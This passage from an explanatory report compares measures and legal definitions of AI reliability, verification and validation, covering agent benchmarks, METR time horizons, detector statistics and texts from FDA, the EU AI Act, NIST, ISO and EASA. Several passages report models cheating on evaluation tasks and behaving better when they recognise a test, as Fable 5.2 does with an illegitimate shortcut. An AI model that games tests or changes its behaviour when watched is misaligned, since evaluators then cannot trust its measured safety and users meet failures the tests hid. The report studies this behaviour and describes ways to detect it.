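This equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that the model succeeds on all of *k* attempts. For independent attempts, this is pᵏ, so a 90% success rate gives

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

over eight attempts. Despite its similar name, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works. A customer-service agent has no such second chance, so pass^k is a better guide to how it will treat customers.

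The 43% assumes that the model has the same 90% chance on every task. An average of 90% can also arise in other ways:

| Model | Average success | Average consistency | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, never on the other 10 | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 43% | Nearly 100% |
| Never succeeds on any task | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

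Of the machine-learning measures, pass^k looks most like reliability in engineering, because it is the probability of several successes in a row. But it measures repeated attempts at one task, while the demands on a product in use vary. If eight users each bring a task drawn at random from the 100, each of the 90% models has a 43% chance of completing all eight correctly. The consistent model still has an advantage, because its developers can find the ten tasks it fails and warn users about them.

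### Princeton's study of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combined several of these measures to test agents. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for airline customers.

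Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity.

Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these groups from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

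The researchers found that the overall score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and rule violations became rarer. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

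Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so an agent can fail much less often without its score changing much. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency is 0.64 both before and after. If the rate rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, even though the agent now fails half the time instead of nine times in ten. In safety engineering, both changes would be large gains in reliability, so an engineer could easily misread the main result to mean that agents still fail about as often as they did two years ago.

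Separating reliability from accuracy is reasonable if the aim is to find out how agents fail. A company deciding which tasks need human review would want to know whether failures occur on the same tasks each time. But an assessor who needs a failure probability has to look at the success rates, which the overall score leaves out.

Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of the overall score, because averages hide rare, severe failures. Safety is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the worst violations have a severity of 1 and minor ones 0.25. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits the worst kind in 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures as mostly harmless with a few catastrophic ones, and recommends measuring everything the agent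 does during a task as well as the final result.

The borrowing from safety engineering is not always exact. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but 10⁻⁵ is the strict end of the band in IEC 61508, which extends up to 10⁻⁴. Their reviewers also led them to consider a title that made clear the work is mainly about measuring reliability, not defining it. They kept the original title because other researchers were already citing it, and added that they offer a working measure, not a formal redefinition.

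### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, builds a success rate into its best-known measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, which is usually several times longer than the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on each task. It then fits a curve of the probability of success against human task time and finds the times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

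Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file, which METR last updated in May 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
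| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons four to ten times shorter and can change the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The uncertainty is large, however. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so either model could have the longer 50% horizon.

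An 80% success rate is still low by the standards of safety engineering. It means one failure in five demands, while even the weakest SIL band allows no more than one in ten. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For a rough idea, we can extend the curve. It is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so the horizon for a success rate *q* is

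T(q) = T(50%) × (T(80%) / T(50%))^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / ln 4).

For the early Mythos Preview, this gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes, compared with 17.4 hours at 50%.

This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. The estimate of three and a half minutes falls in that range, where a small change in the required success rate can change the horizon a great deal.

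A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its 50% horizon, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 on such tasks might therefore be around a third, whereas it would be 0.4% if the model had a 50% chance of success on every task. But each task was run only six times. By the formula for failure-free tests, six successes in six runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on a given task is above about 61%.

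METR has since extended its measurements with a new evaluation of public models, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A high success rate on tasks that a program can score is therefore little evidence of how reliably a model can decide what to study next.

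### Reliable tests and valid tests

Psychologists use "reliability" in another sense, to mean the repeatability of a measurement. They pair it with validity, which means that a test measures what its designers claim it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable in this sense but not valid.

In classical test theory, each observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

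reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

Suppose the true scores of a group of models on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the random error has a standard deviation of 3. The reliability of the benchmark is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64. More than a third of the variance between observed scores is noise, so some of the models are probably ranked in the wrong order.

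A benchmark that is "reliable" in this sense can measure an unreliable product. If a model scores 60% on every run, the measurement is highly repeatable, but the model still fails four times in ten.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who scores the agents. An agent may look better than the others only because the sample contains many tasks that suit it. Repeating the same tasks would not reveal this, so testers also need to vary the sample.

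Validity needs a separate check because a wrong answer key produces the same wrong marks every time. An earlier review found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Wrong keys also distorted other measures. An agent that confidently gave the right answer looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong, and calibration improved noticeably once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

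Cheating can also make a score invalid. According to Metavert, METR measured a 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. More runs would have reduced the random error in each figure, but would not have shown which one measures the ability to do the work.

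### From missed frames to accidents

The detector's test score can look like a failure rate. Suppose a pedestrian is visible in each of the 10,000 test frames, 50 of which the detector got wrong. If the frames are independent, the true miss rate lies between about 0.37% and 0.66% with 95% confidence. The camera takes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, so a miss rate of 0.5% gives

0.005 × 108,000 = 540 misses an hour.

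The confidence interval corresponds to about 400 to 710 misses an hour. This is not a hazard rate, because not every miss is a dangerous failure. If every miss were, the rate would be 54 million times the limit for the weakest safety integrity level, and the car would be unusable.

The detector can miss a pedestrian only when one is in view. If pedestrians are in view for a tenth of the drive, the rate falls from 540 misses an hour to 54.

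Neighbouring frames are also strongly correlated. Suppose the test frames come from 200 encounters with pedestrians, each lasting 50 frames. The 50 misses could be single frames in 50 different encounters. A tracking program, which predicts where a detected pedestrian will be in the next frame, could bridge these gaps of a thirtieth of a second. None of the 200 encounters would then have failed, which supports a failure probability below about 1.5% per encounter, at 95% confidence.

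But all 50 misses could also come from one encounter with a person in a wheelchair, whom the detector missed in every frame. The tracker can't help then, because it has no earlier detection to work from. One encounter in 200 has failed completely, and the 95% interval for the probability of failure per encounter runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The frame error is 0.5% in both tests. The per-encounter intervals are much wider than the per-frame interval because the test contains only 200 encounters, however many frames the camera took.

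Assuming independence can also make the system look far too safe. If the tracker loses a pedestrian after ten missed frames in a row, and misses are independent, the probability of missing any given ten consecutive frames is 0.005¹⁰, or about 10⁻²³. An assessor who accepted that figure would conclude that the system practically never loses anyone. But the misses in the encounter with the wheelchair user were not independent, because whatever made the detector miss the first frame was still there in the next one.

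Most misses are also harmless. A pedestrian who walks along the pavement or stands 100 metres away isn't in danger, and an attentive driver may brake anyway. A better starting point for the hazard rate is

imminent collisions per hour × probability that the system fails in such a situation.

If imminent collisions occur once in 10,000 hours of driving and the system fails to brake in 0.5% of them, it fails about once in 2 million hours. These numbers are only an illustration. The 0.5% can't come from the frame test, because it has to describe encounters in which the car is about to hit someone, and these are probably harder than average. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van is visible for only a few frames, which gives the tracker little data.

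Engineers derived the stop-sign requirement by starting with the whole car and working down to a figure per frame. A supplier who has only that figure needs the same information about the car to work back up to the whole car.

### Weighting failures by how people use the system

Some researchers have tried to turn machine-learning test results into engineering reliability by using the operational profile. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the failure rate in each set of conditions by how often those conditions occur, and adds up the results. For the pedestrian detector, this could look as follows:

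| Conditions | Frames missed | Share of use in a dry town | Share of use in a rainy town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 0.1% | 80% | 50% |
| Rain by day | 1% | 18% | 40% |
| Rain at night | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Weighted miss rate | | 0.46% | 1.45% |

The same network misses three times as many frames in the rainy town. In the dry town, rain at night accounts for 2% of use but over 40% of the misses, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the supplier knows that 2%.

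Dong and colleagues apply this idea to much smaller regions. Local robustness normally gives a yes-or-no answer about the neighbourhood of one input. They instead use the proportion of inputs in that neighbourhood that the model gets wrong, and weight each neighbourhood by the operational profile. This gives an estimate, or a confidence bound, for the probability of misclassifying a random input.

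Unlike a local robustness proof, the method counts wrong answers, gives more weight to inputs that occur often, and tolerates a few failures. Dong and colleagues argue that almost no practical model is robust to every small change to every input, and that users need to know only whether the failure probability is below an acceptable limit.

The method has demanding assumptions. The researchers assume that all inputs in a small enough neighbourhood have the same correct answer, so that they can count wrong answers without labelling every altered image. This is plausible for tiny changes to a picture of a pedestrian. They also need a good estimate of the operational profile, which is hard to get because the number of possible images is enormous. Dong and colleagues tried the method on standard datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, and reported inherent difficulties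 in assessing the reliability of learned components. Even a perfect result would be a probability per input, so the supplier would still have to convert a probability per frame into a probability per encounter.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the engineering definition of reliability to language models. Reliability is then the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. The paper's method, HIP-LLM, arranges tasks in a hierarchy, for example with Python and C++ under coding and law as a separate domain. Results in Python affect the estimate for C++ but not for law. The method then weights each part by how often people use it.

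HIP-LLM is Bayesian. Because assessors may start from different beliefs, it uses a set of them and reports the range of results they lead to. In a simplified example, suppose a model fails on 2 of 100 coding tasks. Before the test, the most optimistic assessor expected a failure rate of 1% and the most pessimistic one expected 20%, and each gives this belief as much weight as the results of ten tasks. After the test, their estimates are 1.9% and 3.6%. The probability that the model completes the next 20 tasks without failure is about 70% for the optimist and 51% for the pessimist. The chance of a longer run of successes is therefore still uncertain, even after a score of 98%.

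Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on several benchmark datasets and conclude that it describes reliability in more detail than a single score does. The method assumes that tasks are independent and that each one starts in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. That fits someone who asks unrelated questions in separate chats, but not an agent that works on one project for hours, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such work needs a different reliability model. The results also depend on how much weight each type of task gets, so a benchmark with equal numbers of legal and coding questions could mislead a company whose staff use the model almost entirely for contracts.

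### How test conditions change the result

The conditions of a test include the software that connects the model to its task. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a special setup called a provider adapter. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

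ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier version of the model. With the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The provider adapter preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. At a medium reasoning setting, its score dropped to 38.6% with the standard setup but stayed above 98% with the adapter.

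Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct, but they describe different systems. A company that uses the adapter in its own product has some reason to expect the higher performance on similar tasks. If its software discards the model's reasoning after each request, the 70.3% is probably a better guide. An engineer making a reliability claim would specify the setup as well as the model, because the setup is part of the "stated conditions".

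Being tested can also change a model's behaviour. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs inside the model, in 43% of transcripts, that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

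A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, did measure such a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, used one task for this comparison, and is described by its author as tentative, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

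An effect of that kind would undermine the statistical methods for showing reliability, because they assume that a system fails as often in use as it does in a test on the same inputs. If Fable 5.2 recognised every test and no real task, testers would measure 7% while users experienced 34%, and running more tests would make the 7% estimate more precise but no closer to 34%. Volkswagen caused a similar problem by programming diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce their emissions during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Testers of language models can similarly compare test results with records of real use, or run the same task with and without signs that it is a test.

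## Definitions in laws, regulatory guidance and standards

Regulators and standards bodies that write about AI have to decide what verification, validation and reliability mean in their texts. Some adopt the engineering definition of validation and ask AI developers to follow it. Others take the term "validation data" from machine learning but use "validation" in its engineering sense elsewhere in the same text.

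A company might train a program on 20,000 chest X-rays to flag possible pneumonia, use 2,000 more to choose the settings, and measure the finished program's performance on 3,000 from other hospitals. Under the European Union's definitions, the 2,000 images are the validation data, but in the American regulator's draft guidance, the phrase refers to data like the 3,000. If the company sells the program in both markets, it therefore can't copy a sentence about its "validation data" from one set of documents into the other.

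### The FDA's request to AI developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers what companies should submit when they apply to market a device that uses AI. The draft notes that the AI community often uses "validation" for "data curation or model tuning". Device law at the time defined validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The draft adopts the legal definition and asks companies not to call training and tuning "validation" in their applications.

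The mention of data curation is slightly odd, since machine-learning practitioners seldom use "validation" to mean cleaning and selecting data. The part about tuning matches Ripley's usage. In this passage, FDA refers to a glossary from an international forum of device regulators.

FDA also offers replacement terms. "Development" covers training, tuning and an intermediate step called tuning evaluation, which AI developers often call internal testing. "Test data" means data used for verification and validation, never for development. In these terms, the X-ray company used 22,000 images for development and 3,000 as test data.

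The request has little legal force, because FDA guidance isn't binding and the draft explains that "should" marks a recommendation. A company that describes its tuning as validation would break no rule, though the reviewer might ask it more questions. Al-Faruque's trade press article, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025), uses the request as its example of FDA's effort to clear up differences in terminology. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025) calls it an "admonition" to use the word only as device law defines it, which is a little stronger than FDA's own wording.

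The draft also describes two parts of validating an AI device. Performance validation measures how well the device works in the patients it is meant for. FDA considers data from a single site generally insufficient for this, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also wants separate results for subgroups of patients. Human factors validation tests whether the intended users can work with the device without making dangerous errors. The X-ray program can cause harm even with an excellent score if a radiologist takes the absence of a flag to mean that the lungs are healthy. Where FDA doesn't require a full human factors study, it suggests a simpler usability evaluation.

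Performance validation is much like the final test in machine learning, but with stricter rules about where the data come from. FDA asks which version of the model the company tested to make sure nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test results, because reusing a test set can inflate the scores. Performance validation also includes showing that the device meets its performance specifications, which an engineer trained on ISO 9000 would probably call verification.

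FDA sometimes writes "validation data". It warns, for example, that a study may not show how a model performs on American patients if much of the validation data comes from abroad. Here the phrase means the data for the final clinical study, which follows from FDA's definition of validation. An AI developer would expect it to mean data used to tune a model during development.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-priority list. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, the head of FDA's device centre, told a conference that the agency was reviewing comments and planned to finalize the guidance, MedTech Dive (2026) reported. FDA then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. FDA has also published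 a paper on devices that use generative AI, but the paper is only for discussion and sets no expectations about evidence, according to Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI*.

### The definition that FDA replaced

The legal definition of validation in the draft guidance is no longer in force. It came from section 820.3(z) of FDA's quality system regulation, the rules on how manufacturers design and make devices. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of those rules with ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices, effective 2 February 2026. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online text of the rules as they stood in July 2026, does not define validation but refers to the definitions in ISO 13485 and ISO 9000.

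The two definitions differ slightly. Under the old one, a company had to confirm that the requirements "can be consistently fulfilled", while under ISO 9000 it confirms that they "have been fulfilled". If the X-ray program reaches its target once, on the 3,000 images, that result fits the ISO 9000 wording. To meet the old definition, the company would also need a reason to expect the same result next month and on the next scanner, which brings that definition closer to reliability.

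In practice the difference is probably small. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially the same, and ISO 13485 has its own clause on design validation, which requires a manufacturer to show that the product is capable of meeting the requirements for its intended use. The draft guidance also keeps the word "consistently" in its description of validation.

Manufacturers had asked for a table matching the old rules to the new ones. FDA declined because it thought the two texts were organised so differently that a direct comparison would be cumbersome. It did adopt ISO 9000's definition of verification, as many manufacturers had recommended. It also dropped its planned definitions of "process validation" (whether a factory process reliably turns out good products) and "design validation" (whether the design suits its users), because it thought the general terms in the ISO standards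 covered both. A reader who finds "validation" alone in a manufacturer's records may now have to work out which kind is meant. The ambiguity matters less for software, since every copy is the same.

The current text on eCFR still requires manufacturers to validate device designs. It applies the ISO 13485 clause on design and development, which has separate steps for verification and validation, to every device in the two higher risk classes and to devices in the lowest class if software automates them. The draft guidance still quotes an old provision on testing devices "under actual or simulated use conditions", but the section that contained it is now empty. FDA said in a footnote that it would update such references once the new rules applied.

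### Validation data in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applications. *Article 3* uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense. It defines validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and "for tuning its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", in part to prevent overfitting. Non-learnable parameters are settings such as the number of layers.

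The Act calls the data used in the final measurement "testing data". Under the definition, which also appears in the EU AI Act's *Article 10*, this data provides "an independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. The definition of validation data also mentions an evaluation but omits the word "independent". An independent evaluation should give a fair score, whereas one that is not independent may give a score that is too high.

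Article 10 requires good data management for the training, validation and testing sets, which must be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose. So if the job-application program is meant for hospitals that hire nurses, its tuning data must suit that purpose too. But choosing settings with suitable data doesn't confirm that the program serves the hospitals.

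The Act does require such confirmation, under the name of testing. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose" and comply with the Act's requirements. An engineer would call the first validation and the second verification. A provider that searches the Act for "validation" could easily miss the most important passage on the duty to validate.

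Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines only one kind of verification, biometric verification, which means checking that a person is who they claim to be. It does not define reliability. Article 15 instead sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Validation procedures in the same Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, a provider's quality management system must cover "design verification" and, in a separate point, "examination, test and validation procedures". The EU AI Act doesn't define "validation" on its own, so readers must decide whether these procedures relate to validation data.

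The timing of the procedures suggests that they are something other than tuning, because providers must carry them out before, during and after the development of the system. Before development begins, engineers can review the system's requirements, but there is no model to tune. After development, they can test the finished system where people will use it. A provider might tune the model again when retraining it, but "after development" would be a strange way to describe retraining.

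The origin of the wording supports the same reading. Decision 768/2008/EC has provided model rules for quality systems in EU product law since 2008. These rules refer to "design control and design verification", to examinations and tests "before, during and after manufacture", and to how often the manufacturer carries them out. Article 17 repeats most of this, replaces manufacture with development, and adds the word "validation". Its wording therefore comes from rules written for products such as lifts and pressure equipment, which have no tuning data.

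People who advise companies on the Act also read it in the engineering sense. In its *Quality management system guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, asks providers to keep records showing that a system has passed verification and validation after each change, to ensure that it keeps its defined levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can't "pass" tuning, so the agency must mean a check against requirements. The guideline isn't legally binding.

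A draft European standard that turns Article 17 into auditable rules follows the same reading. The law firm CMS's account of the draft, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, lists "verification and validation" among the subjects a quality management system must cover. The German electrotechnical association VDE places both under design and development controls, alongside change management.

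Annex IV makes the engineering reading harder to apply to the whole Act. It requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include "the validation and testing procedures used" and information about "the validation and testing data used". Because the procedures appear beside the data, and Article 3 defines validation data as tuning data, the most natural reading is that the provider must describe how it tuned and tested the model, which is the machine-learning workflow. But the same item also lists signed test reports and measures of compliance with the Act's other requirements, and these look more like engineering evidence.

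"Validation" probably has the engineering sense in Article 17 and at least partly covers tuning in Annex IV. A provider can satisfy both by describing the work it did. For example, the provider of the job-application program could write that it compared 40 models on 5,000 old applications, and state separately that recruiters in three hospitals tried the finished program for a month.

### Dates and missing standards

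The definitions already apply, but the duties in Article 17 and Annex IV do not yet. The chapter containing the definitions has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as systems used in employment, apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

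EU lawmakers postponed the original dates to these in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason was the delay in preparing the harmonised standards, the European standards that set out in technical detail how to meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

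They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems. This is presumably the final version of the draft that CMS and VDE describe. CMS notes that a standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal references it. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. For now, providers have to interpret "validation" largely from the Act's own text.

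### NIST's "valid and reliable"

American companies outside regulated sectors are more likely to use NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats the first, "valid and reliable", as the basis for the others.

Validation has its ISO 9000 meaning. Reliability has the meaning given in the 2022 trustworthiness vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. This is close to the safety engineer's definition, but it says "ability" instead of "probability", so it doesn't require a number.

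The definition is surprisingly strict if we take it literally. Suppose the X-ray program recognises 90% of pneumonia cases, and a hospital sees 30 cases a month. If the errors are independent, the probability of a month without a missed case is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

By that measure the program is very unreliable, though its developers may consider 90% a good result. NIST's explanation of reliability is less strict than its definition, because there NIST describes reliability as a goal for the "overall correctness" of the system's operation under the expected conditions over time. A company could reasonably cite an accuracy figure to show that it meets this goal, and accuracy is the simplest meaning of "reliability" in machine learning.

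NIST groups the checking activities under the abbreviation TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) and places them throughout a system's life. They include "model validation" during development and "system validation" at deployment. System validation is clearly the engineering activity. Model validation could mean comparing candidate models on a tuning set or testing the chosen model against its requirements, and the framework doesn't specify which.

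In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a proposed standard on TEVV. It is part of a project in which NIST writes early drafts and gives them to standards bodies, which can change them freely. The outline has no legal force, and companies can't claim to comply with it.

### Two vocabularies from ISO and IEC

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee. The committee's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, was published in 2022 and uses the general engineering definitions of verification and validation. It also defines validation data as data for comparing the performance of candidate models, and test data as data for assessing the final model.

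In this vocabulary, therefore, validation data are not the data used for validation. The standard's description of an AI system's life cycle shows this. If a system goes on learning while in use, the standard adds a stage called "continuous validation", in which people use test data to keep checking that the system works correctly. Someone who had read only the definition of validation would probably have expected them to use validation data.

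The vocabulary is consistent, because each term has its own definition and the notes require the two sets to be disjoint. An expert reader can use it without error. But few people who already know what "validation" means would look up "validation data", so the definition would not help most of them.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", wording that comes from an information security standard. This definition includes neither a period of time nor stated conditions. The definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723, which dates from the same year and which NIST used, includes both. An AI supplier can therefore choose between two definitions from the same standards bodies. If its model gives the same correct answers in five runs, the supplier has some evidence of reliability under the first definition but very little under the second.

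This family of standards also covers verification in the mathematical sense. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which yield the kind of proof that VNN-COMP's tools produce. Because the standard calls this an assessment of robustness, readers are less likely to take the result as proof that a network meets all its requirements.

Newer documents deal with testing and functional safety. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) applies the general software testing standards to AI systems. The committee has also been working on a companion part on verification and validation, which mainly covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Applied to AI, these engineering terms become broad enough to include both a proof about a network and a trial of a whole system.

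ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the functional safety of AI and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to the first class. Those standards don't fully fit the second, but engineers can use other methods to make up the difference. No such methods are known for the third. The report identifies the lack of a prior specification as a problem for verification and validation, the same gap that Jöckel and colleagues found in their comparison of testing terms. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 specifications are meant to provide them.

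### Requirements and data in aviation

Aviation's use of "validation" clashes most sharply with machine learning's, because in aviation the word means checking the requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to fit machine learning into this scheme. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine-learning applications, published in 2024, sets out "learning assurance". Learning assurance is a planned set of activities that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements.

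EASA uses "validation" in two senses. Applicants validate the requirements for the learned component, which is the aviation sense. Later, they train the model and tune it using a validation data set, which is the machine learning sense. They then evaluate the trained model on the test data set, in a step EASA calls learning process verification.

Suppose a company scores its finished network on images that nobody has used before. EASA would call this verification, the EU AI Act calls it testing, and FDA would count it towards performance validation if the images came from suitable patients. The names differ because EASA compares the score with a requirement that engineers have already validated, while FDA is more interested in how the device will perform in the patients it is meant for.

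EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Its users will also work with ARP4754, so the same project is likely to have both validated requirements and a validation data set.

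The AI Act leaves aircraft and cars mostly to their own laws, but the EU must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for them. Those requirements include Article 10, which refers to validation data sets, but not Article 17. The supplier of the pedestrian detector would therefore get the tuning sense of validation from the AI Act and would need the car industry's own standards for the engineering sense.

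### The texts side by side

The legal force in this table is that of late 2026.

| Text | Legal force | Verification | Validation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Recommendations, still in draft in October 2026 | Engineering sense; uses test data | Engineering sense, including tests with users; companies should not use it for tuning | "Reliably" appears in its everyday sense |
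| US device regulation, Part 820 | Binding | ISO 9000 definition | ISO 9000 definition | No definition of its own |
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | "Design verification" comes from product law, without a definition | "Validation data" are for tuning; "validation procedures" are probably engineering in Article 17 and mixed in Annex IV | No definition; the Act regulates accuracy and robustness |
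| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Part of TEVV | ISO 9000 definition, but "model validation" is ambiguous | Ability to perform without failure, for a given time and under given conditions |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Voluntary | Specified requirements fulfilled | Requirements for an intended use fulfilled; "validation data" are for comparing models | Consistent intended behaviour and results |
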